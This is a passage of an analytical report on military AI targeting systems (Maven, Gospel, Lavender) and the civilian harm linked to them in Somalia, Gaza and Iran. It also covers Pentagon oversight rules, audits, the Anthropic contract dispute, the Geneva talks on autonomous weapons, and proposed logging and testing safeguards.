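|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
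| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the increase in strikes, and 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. Maven may still have contributed to the 35, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

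The rise in harm per strike could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and "more than 1 in 5" of 153 probably means 31 to 34. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap that large would arise roughly 14% to 25% of the time. Researchers would need data on about 600 strikes in each period to reliably detect an increase from 14% to 20%.

Even a clear increase could have other causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". US forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. The Nation's *Death From Above* describes how the looser rules widened the range of people US forces could attack. Donald Bolduc, a general who had led US special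 operations in Africa, said the change altered the burden of proof.

Trump made this change in March 2017, so Airwars' "before" period combines about 15 months under the older rules with nine months under the looser ones. The older rules weren't constant either. *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*, from The War Horse, reports that in 2016 the Obama administration had already allowed strikes to protect American and African troops. It also cites an Airwars count of 19 strikes that year. If Airwars used the same definition in both counts, about 45 of the 64 earlier strikes took place in 2017. Strikes would then have more than doubled in a year with almost no help from Maven.

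It would be fairer to compare the nine months of looser rules before Maven arrived with the nine months after. Airwars' records should make that possible, but with only a few dozen strikes in each period, only a very large effect would be detectable.

Strike counts from later presidencies also suggest that policy mattered more than software. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by three-quarters under Biden even though Project Maven continued and expanded, but the extent of Maven's support for operations in Somalia in those years isn't public. An investigation of 884 US and coalition air operations in four countries, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, also linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes (Axadle's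 *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*).

People who took part describe poor checking that had little to do with algorithms. A drone pilot and strike-cell analyst who served in Somalia in 2018 said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes", according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. On 1 April that year, a US strike killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had accepted a lift on the way to visit relatives. A Pentagon inquiry found that the strike had followed procedure (Pulitzer Center, 2023). The strike falls in Airwars' "after" period, but nobody outside the military knows whether AI contributed to it.

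The death counts depend on which incidents Airwars includes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, while the new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years. The new analysis may include incidents with weaker evidence, or Airwars may have revised its records. Weaker reports could distort the comparison if, say, more local journalists were covering strikes by 2019. The US military's own counts may be too low, since The Intercept (2020) reported that looser targeting standards may have led the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

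The Somali figures therefore don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they can't show that it made them more dangerous. Bot Mutiny quotes The Intercept's view that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it.

One case from Syria does show how AI could increase harm without making a technical error. During the 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's detectors found a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm labourer on his way home, lost an arm, and two of his friends died. The system had correctly identified a vehicle. The fatal mistake was judging the men in it to be a threat, which nobody would have had to do without the detection. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released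 the results of a second review.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites as targets, while its Lavender system reportedly rates people on how likely they are to be militants.

The Israeli army has acknowledged the Gospel and promoted its speed. Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* quotes the army's boast that its "target factory" worked around the clock and completed more than 12,000 targets in 27 days, or about 440 a day. Israel attacked some 25,000 targets in just over two months, more than four times as many as in its previous wars in Gaza. In the past, Israel sometimes ran out of known targets, which limited the bombing. The higher count could mean that AI removed that limit, but it could also mean that the government wanted a much larger war after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and accepted more civilian deaths.

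Most public information about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their contacts and how often they changed phones, and scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100. At one stage it had marked 37,000 people. Officers checked a random sample of several hundred, found that about 90% had links to a militant group, and began to rely on the list. They then often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

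If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people. With a sample of 300, the 95% interval would run from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. The real figure could lie outside that range, because the army would have had to decide who counted as a militant. A civil servant in a Hamas-run ministry, for example, would count as a correct match only under a loose definition.

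At twenty seconds per name, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. Checking for a male voice would reveal when a woman had been marked by mistake, since the armed groups didn't use women as fighters, but not when a man had been marked because he had inherited a militant's phone.

Lavender's 10% error rate may account for only a minority of the deaths, though it has attracted most of the attention. The same officers said the army allowed strikes on junior militants that it expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians. Suppose 100 such strikes hit people's homes and each killed three bystanders on average. Ten of the men targeted would be misidentified, and 300 bystanders would die. Without these errors, the ten men and about 30 bystanders would be spared, but about 270 bystanders would still die under the same rule on acceptable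 harm.

The army disputes this account. It told reporters that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm case by case. The dispute over the word "database" may be partly about labels, since software that combines records into a score is making a prediction even if its owner calls it a database. Logs of how long analysts kept each file open could largely settle the factual dispute over how they check targets, but the army hasn't published any.

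The army also argues that its systems make attacks more precise. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* contrasts this with Abraham's view that AI gave Israel the results of carpet bombing with the legitimacy of a data-driven campaign. The essay doesn't treat AI as the only cause of the deaths. Both positions could be partly right, because a force that becomes more precise can still make more mistakes if it attacks more often. If it makes 100 attacks with a 10% error rate, it hits the wrong place ten times. If better software halves the error rate but the force makes 300 attacks, it hits the wrong place 15 times.

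### The war in Iran

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds, and O'Connor reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month. That implies an average of just over 400 a day after the first day, close to the rate at which Israel had produced targets in Gaza.

This pace doesn't show how much AI contributed, because an attacker who chooses the date can prepare the target list months ahead, and the number of aircraft and missiles then sets the speed. By the US air command's count, coalition aircraft hit nearly 20,000 aim points in about a month during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One target can contain several aim points, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a fast air campaign was clearly possible without Maven. AI might have let Centcom run such a campaign with fewer staff, or replace targets more quickly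 once the prepared list ran down, but there is no public data on either saving.

By July the designated targets "had been mostly exhausted", Cooper told officials in Washington, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November, and few tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, the systems produce targets efficiently but don't address whether hitting them will achieve anything.

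That seems right, though it criticizes the strategy more than the software. A staff working by hand could also have struck 13,000 targets without a plan for reopening the strait. O'Connor writes that former officials say the systems largely did what their designers intended, which fits poorly with a headline about betrayal. AI may still have made the strategic mistake easier. A display that counts targets struck gives commanders a figure to report every morning, and with a steady supply of new targets they can put off discussing what the bombing is for.

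AI can also misinform the people above the targeting staff. CNN reported in September, according to Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of the Newsweek analysis, that AI-produced intelligence had led US officials to believe wrongly that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They discovered the error only after moving forces to make the ship submit to an inspection, and one source said the incident had nearly started a war. The account illustrates the risk, but it is weak evidence about any particular system because it relies on unnamed sources and doesn't identify the kind of software.

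### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) describes at least two strikes on the school and cites a Drop Site News count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168.

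The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images that Amnesty International analysed show a wall between them by 2016. The preliminary US inquiry, which reporters learned of in early March, concluded that American forces hit the school because of "outdated" targeting information, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*.

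In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had also found over-reliance on AI. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV gave more details in its summary of a US press report published on 19 September. By 2018, commercial satellite images of the site showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A US intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the old entry remained for about seven more years. Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

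These findings come from officials who spoke to reporters, because the Pentagon hasn't published its report. In July, members of Congress demanded that it release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that month that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the findings still had not been released.

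If the leaks are accurate, people had recorded the school as a military site years earlier, and AI didn't pick it out of an image or invent a reason to attack it. The staff wrongly assumed that the software was doing a check that, according to Palantir, was somebody else's job. This is the kind of automation bias that leads to omissions.

The United States has made such a mistake without AI. In 1999 its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials identified the wrong building as their target and databases didn't show the embassy's new address. So US forces might well have hit the school in Minab even if Centcom had never bought Maven. But a staff without Maven might have felt obliged to look at a recent picture, and the leaks don't show which is more likely.

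Speed is a weaker explanation for the first day than for later ones. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a target with recent images. Checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours for a team of 50. The United States chose when to start the war, so it could probably have found the time. Targets that staff identified during the fighting would have been much harder to recheck.

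### The case for the systems

Defenders of military AI say that Minab shows the failings of human intelligence work. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, the blogger benvanroo compares the criticism to blaming a self-driving car for a crash that a human driver caused, and argues that people blame AI merely for being present. Lawfare also doubts that AI was the main problem. It blames a deeply flawed target-selection process and argues that the US military already has what it needs to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm.

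Software could have helped catch this mistake. A program can compare the date of a database entry with the date of the last human review and reject anything too old. A detector could look for playgrounds and sports pitches within 200 m of every target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes some people who see AI as a way to reduce civilian deaths and others who consider it no substitute for professional judgment. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians.

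But the fact that one tool could catch stale data does not excuse another that, according to its maker, wasn't responsible for doing so. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, told Newsweek that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He says that many civilian deaths come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing tasks. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise calls for analysts who know when to question a machine's recommendation.

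The case for self-driving cars also rests on a kind of evidence that is missing for Maven. Companies and regulators can count crashes per mile with and without self-driving software, but nobody has published a similar comparison for Maven. It is therefore unproven whether Maven saves civilian lives or leads to more civilian deaths.

### Separating AI's effect from everything else

The effect of AI on a strike is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the same staff had handled the same target without it. Outsiders can see only what happened. They can compare periods or wars, but armed forces seldom change only their software. In Somalia, the rules and the tempo also changed. In Gaza, the scale of the war and the number of civilian deaths that commanders would accept changed too. Before and during the Iran war, the Pentagon was also cutting its civilian protection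 staff. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. If civilian harm rose, an analyst would have to work out how much was due to faster targeting and how much to having fewer people check it.

In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, had spoken of using computer vision to identify possible threats around the time of the strike (Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*). When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had helped select the target, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used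 AI in specific strikes (Airwars, 2026). If that is true, the Pentagon can't calculate Maven's error rate in combat, even for internal use.

Fairly ordinary records could show how often people caught the software's mistakes, but only if they covered rejected targets as well as those that forces struck.

| Record kept for each target | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Software version, recommendation and confidence score | Whether AI found or ranked the target |
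| Dates of the newest image and the last human review | Whether the information was stale |
| Time each reviewer spent and any changes made | Whether approval involved real checking |
| Rules in force and rank of the person who approved | Whether looser rules explain a change in harm |
| Civilian harm found by the military and by outside monitors | Whether the strike hit what the staff expected |

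With such records, researchers could compare strikes made under the same rules just before and after a unit received new software. If commands adopted it at different times, researchers could also check whether harm changed in each command when the software arrived or in all of them at once. These comparisons could still mislead, because staff may use AI for the most urgent or confusing targets, which would make it look worse than it is, or for easy ones, which would make it look better.

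An experiment with old files would avoid much of this difficulty. The Pentagon could take real target packages from past wars, including some whose targets turned out to include schools or homes, and limit the data to what staff had at the time. Officers who didn't know the outcomes would then review the packages, using Maven for only a randomly chosen half. About 200 flawed packages in each half would usually be enough to detect a fall in missed errors from 20% to 10%, and no civilians would be at risk.

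## Audits, rules and the supervision of fielded systems

Before a large US weapon reaches a unit, the developer normally tests it, one of the service's own test agencies tries it out with ordinary crews, and military lawyers review whether it is lawful. The Pentagon's test office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress. After delivery, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and the Pentagon's inspector general can audit the programme. Software that a headquarters subscribes to, or a model that a platoon downloads, may bypass most of these checks.

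### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and took its present form in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the international talks in Geneva, the US government explained that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation and that such judgment need not mean manual control. A ship's crew facing a missile ten seconds away may have time only to switch on an automatic gun, while a crew hunting a parked launcher can study it for an hour. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes a breach hard to prove. Inspectors can confirm that a weapon has an off switch, but they could easily disagree about whether its operator had enough time and information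 to exercise judgment.

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both reviews. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first and its acquisition chief for the second. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need, but not the legal review. Congress receives an annual report on approvals, but the public doesn't know how many weapons have gone through the process.

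Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as most drones with terminal guidance would be. The directive doesn't apply to software that isn't part of a weapon, so it doesn't cover most decision-support systems. A program that ranks 1,000 targets for an officer may influence far more strikes than a drone that chooses between two lorries by itself, yet only the drone needs the three officials' approval. The usual justification is that the officer makes the decision, but that argument is weaker where automation bias is strong. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover such software, but they set broad aims, such as traceability, and don't require anyone's approval.

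The June 2026 presidential memorandum allowed 90 days for updating the Pentagon's policy, and that period ended in September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. By law, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so legislators should learn of a revision even if the public doesn't. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

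The unpublished targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check how the rest of the unpublished text limits such systems.

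Responsibility for these weapons is also shifting inside the Pentagon. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to create a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. Vincent reported that the leaders of Project Agincourt issued the December deadlines for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Having one manager could make it clearer who is responsible for a faulty drone, provided someone outside the manager's office still tests the drones.

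### What auditors found, and who is left to test

Public audits of military AI mostly concern management. In February 2022 the GAO reported that the Pentagon had counted at least 685 AI projects the year before. A month later it found that the Pentagon had no complete plan for finishing that inventory. In June 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, and in December that it hadn't formally defined its AI workforce. Without a complete inventory of AI systems, an organisation will struggle to tell units which ones need retesting.

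In 2020 the inspector general examined security at four Pentagon organisations and two contractors that worked on AI. These organisations and contractors didn't consistently enforce strong passwords, scan for vulnerabilities or produce reports on user activity. Five years later the Army found a similar gap in logging in its new command software, which suggests that developers still treat it as something to add later.

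None of these audits gives an error rate for a detector or a language model. Measuring those rates is the job of testers, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. He said the office's redundant functions slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year. If the office oversees roughly 250 programmes, its load has risen from about 2.7 programmes per staff member to 5.4.

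The test office is valuable because it is independent of the military services, which want the weapons and whose own agencies run most of the tests. Those agencies can still test weapons after Hegseth's cuts to the office. But AI adds to the office's work because a model can change every few weeks. The Pentagon issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems only in December 2024, five months before the cuts.

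A good test also has to lead to a full repair, which didn't happen with Patriot before 2003.

### Speed, waivers and contract language

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy gives officials new ways around the remaining checks. It sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and it lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. The board can't waive the law that requires operational tests before full-rate production of major weapons. But many rules on AI are internal policy, and smaller software purchases are often subject to few other rules.

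Waivers can be reasonable. A unit that needs a new detector for drones attacking it tonight shouldn't wait six months for a certificate. The risk is that nobody does the test once the emergency has passed. If every waiver expired after, say, 90 days, somebody would have to reconsider it.

The strategy also required officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days, and directed buyers to choose models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. ASIS International's *Legal Report* notes that this instruction came while Anthropic's contract still contained two such limits.

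### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Anthropic's terms forbade autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon asked for wording that permitted "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Anthropic later told a court that it had agreed to drop every restriction except those two (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

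Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to accept. When it didn't, he announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) recounts. On 4 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement because it applied only to contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

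The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they reached different results.

| Date (2026) | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin blocks the government's measures for the time being | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the other designation but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech and denied it due process | |
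| 25 September | | Upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | | The government opposes one |

In March, Lin wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). In August she found the Pentagon's conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, because officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban. That ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, MeriTalk reported.

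The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the war with Iran. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the contract allowed. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the statute applies to a company's conduct, whatever its motives (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

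The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November, and no settlement had become public by early December. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported the government's argument that the case raises no question important enough for the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

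The Pentagon's best argument is that a staff that has built its work around a model can't replace it in the middle of a battle, so a supplier that can change the model's behaviour has some power over operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a conservative policy institute, calls this "operational uncertainty". There is also a democratic argument that elected governments and the law, not a company's terms of service, should decide how a country fights.

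Anthropic replies that it doesn't want a say in operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the two limits concern broad areas of use and argued that today's most capable models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The majority interpreted "manipulate" in the statute as "arrange, operate, or control". The company warns that this reading would reach almost any government contractor, since most software suppliers can do those things with their product.

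The Pentagon and Anthropic still disagree about what the limits were. In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic described to the court. Michael may have meant the terms that applied before the company made its concessions, but the public record doesn't show whether he did.

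The Pentagon could solve much of the practical problem by keeping a fixed copy of a model on its own servers, testing it, and forbidding changes without its consent. That would remove most of the fear of remote changes, but not the fear of refusals that the developer had already trained into the model. Suppliers also have little ability to enforce their limits at the tactical edge. For example, OpenAI cannot see what a platoon asks EdgeRunner 20B, which was built from its open model.

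### Legal duties and who answers for a mistake

Permitting "all lawful uses" leaves the law as the main limit. The law of war requires anyone who plans or carries out an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. They may not attack even a military target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage they anticipate. They must also take feasible precautions, including verifying the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

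A detector can help with distinction, but a target's legal category often depends on behaviour. Attacking a soldier who is surrendering is a crime, for example, yet he looks much like one who isn't. Where launchers are rare, most alarms can be false, so a commander who fires on an alarm alone when a drone could check the target has probably failed to take a feasible precaution.

Proportionality is harder to automate because it has no formula. Software can estimate that 12 people are in a building, but how much destroying it would help the campaign depends on the commander's plan, which the image doesn't show.

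The duty to call off an attack is hardest to meet when a weapon has lost its communications link. The commander then has to take precautions before launch, by choosing the place, time and weapon.

When a strike goes wrong, the state remains responsible under international law, whatever software it used. Punishing an individual is harder, since war crimes generally require intent or at least awareness of a serious risk. Commanders can be liable for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented, but a program can't commit a crime. Responsibility can also be spread among many people, as at Minab, where leaked accounts attribute the failure to several people and organisations. Naming one person who must verify the age of every target entry and record having done so requires no new legal theory. This wouldn't prevent every mistake, but investigators would know who was responsible for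 the check.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that limits arms such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from a draft that an expert group had been writing (Stop Killer Robots (2025)). By August 2026 the number had passed 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Consensus required concessions, though. Earlier in the year, Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reported that some participants regretted the loss of previously agreed wording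 on predictability, traceability and reliability.

In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and about 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua, even though its forces depend heavily on AI-guided drones.

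On 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument". The expert group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). Both reactions are fair, because the parties have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, but any of them can still block it in 2028.

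A treaty might also cover less than its supporters hope. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that China supported a ban in 2018, but with criteria so implausible that few real weapons would fall under it. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so they leave out targeting aids such as Maven and Lavender. The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover these aids either, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

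### Human control and human command

Supporters of a treaty often ask for "meaningful human control". Versions differ, but usually a person must understand the weapon, target and surroundings well enough to make an informed decision about an attack, and should be able to intervene. The expert group now uses a looser phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Hepworth and colleagues argue that control is the wrong standard for increasingly autonomous machines because it assumes simple robots and a person who micromanages them. They propose "meaningful human command", which borrows from mission command, the philosophy many Western armies use to run their human units. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the limits and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to act. Under the Australian doctrine that the proposal draws on, the commander keeps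 responsibility, authority and accountability throughout.

Command suits the tactical edge well. If a link may fail at any moment, a standard that requires constant intervention will either ground the drones or tempt units to ignore it. Command also makes people think beforehand, when they have more time.

The main objection is that mission command relies on qualities that soldiers have and current machines mostly lack. A sergeant told to stop launchers firing from a wood will hold back if refugees walk into it, because she understands what the order was for, while a drone with the same order has only coordinates, a clock and a list of vehicle types. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede this by answering "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. They also overstate the contrast with control, since many advocates of control already accept limits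 on area, duration and target type as a form of it and don't expect anyone to steer a weapon until impact.

A workable compromise is to have people decide the intent and machines enforce the limits. The main disagreement is then whether someone must have seen the particular target. Advocates of control would usually say yes, at least when people may be hit. Under command, it could be enough for someone to have approved the area and the class of target.

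### A platoon whose link is down

Suppose a platoon has had no contact with its company for six hours. It has a laptop that runs a language model, a scouting drone with a detector, and four attack drones with terminal guidance. The scouting drone finds a launcher. The platoon leader looks at the video, decides that the launcher is real and alone, and sends an attack drone. Jamming cuts the pilot's link for the last ten seconds of the flight.

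Most versions of human control would probably allow this attack, because the leader chose the target on fresh information. The command standard would also allow it if it fell within the company's orders. The two standards could give different results if the leader sends a drone into the wood to find a launcher by itself. Human control is then doubtful because nobody has seen the target, but a commander could have authorised the search that morning. The search would also make the drone an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The senior officials would not have had to review any of the platoon's AI for the earlier attack.

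Supervision would therefore rest on what the platoon carries with it.

| Safeguard | On the attack drone | On the laptop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset limits | Boundary, time limit and permitted targets, locked before launch | Blocks on tasks such as nominating targets | Civilians may move into the permitted area |
| Local log | Video and commands, copied to the pilot's controller while the link lasts | Questions, answers and who approved them | The drone destroys its own copy |
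| Version record | Model number shown at start-up and stored with each attack | The same, plus the date of its documents | Units may swap devices without noting it |
| Abort | Pilot's command, plus automatic abort if the drone loses its lock or leaves the area | Leader stops using the model and works by hand | Jamming can block the pilot's command |
| Test after every update | Old and new detector run on the same stored images | Fixed questions with known answers | Stored tests don't contain new enemy tricks |

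Limits should have an expiry time, because an area that was empty at dawn may be full of people by noon. A platoon leader who can't reach the company should be able to tighten the limits but not loosen them. The platoon might miss an opportunity as a result, but a cut link shouldn't give anyone more authority to use force.

Logs take little storage. If each detection takes a 50-kilobyte image and a kilobyte of text, 1,000 of them need about 51 MB. It is harder to get a busy unit to hand over its logs and someone at headquarters to read them.

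Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and main datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule covers software development, not the models in fielded systems, such as a drone's detector, but extending it to them would take little more than a line in each log.

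For terminal guidance, aborting when the drone loses its visual lock is a better default than aborting when it loses its link. It prevents the software from picking a substitute target, and a jammer can't stop every attack by cutting the link. The drawback is that some drones will be wasted when smoke breaks the lock.

The platoon can also run a basic test without any link. Suppose it stores 200 labelled pictures of launchers, and the old detector finds 180 of them while an updated one finds 170. If the platoon had tested each version on different pictures, a gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Using the same pictures lets it count the launchers that only one version found. If the new detector misses 14 that the old one found and finds four that the old one missed, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the platoon should keep the old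 version. A drone's processor can run both versions in well under a minute. The set also needs plenty of pictures of lorries and tractors, or the test won't detect a rise in false alarms.
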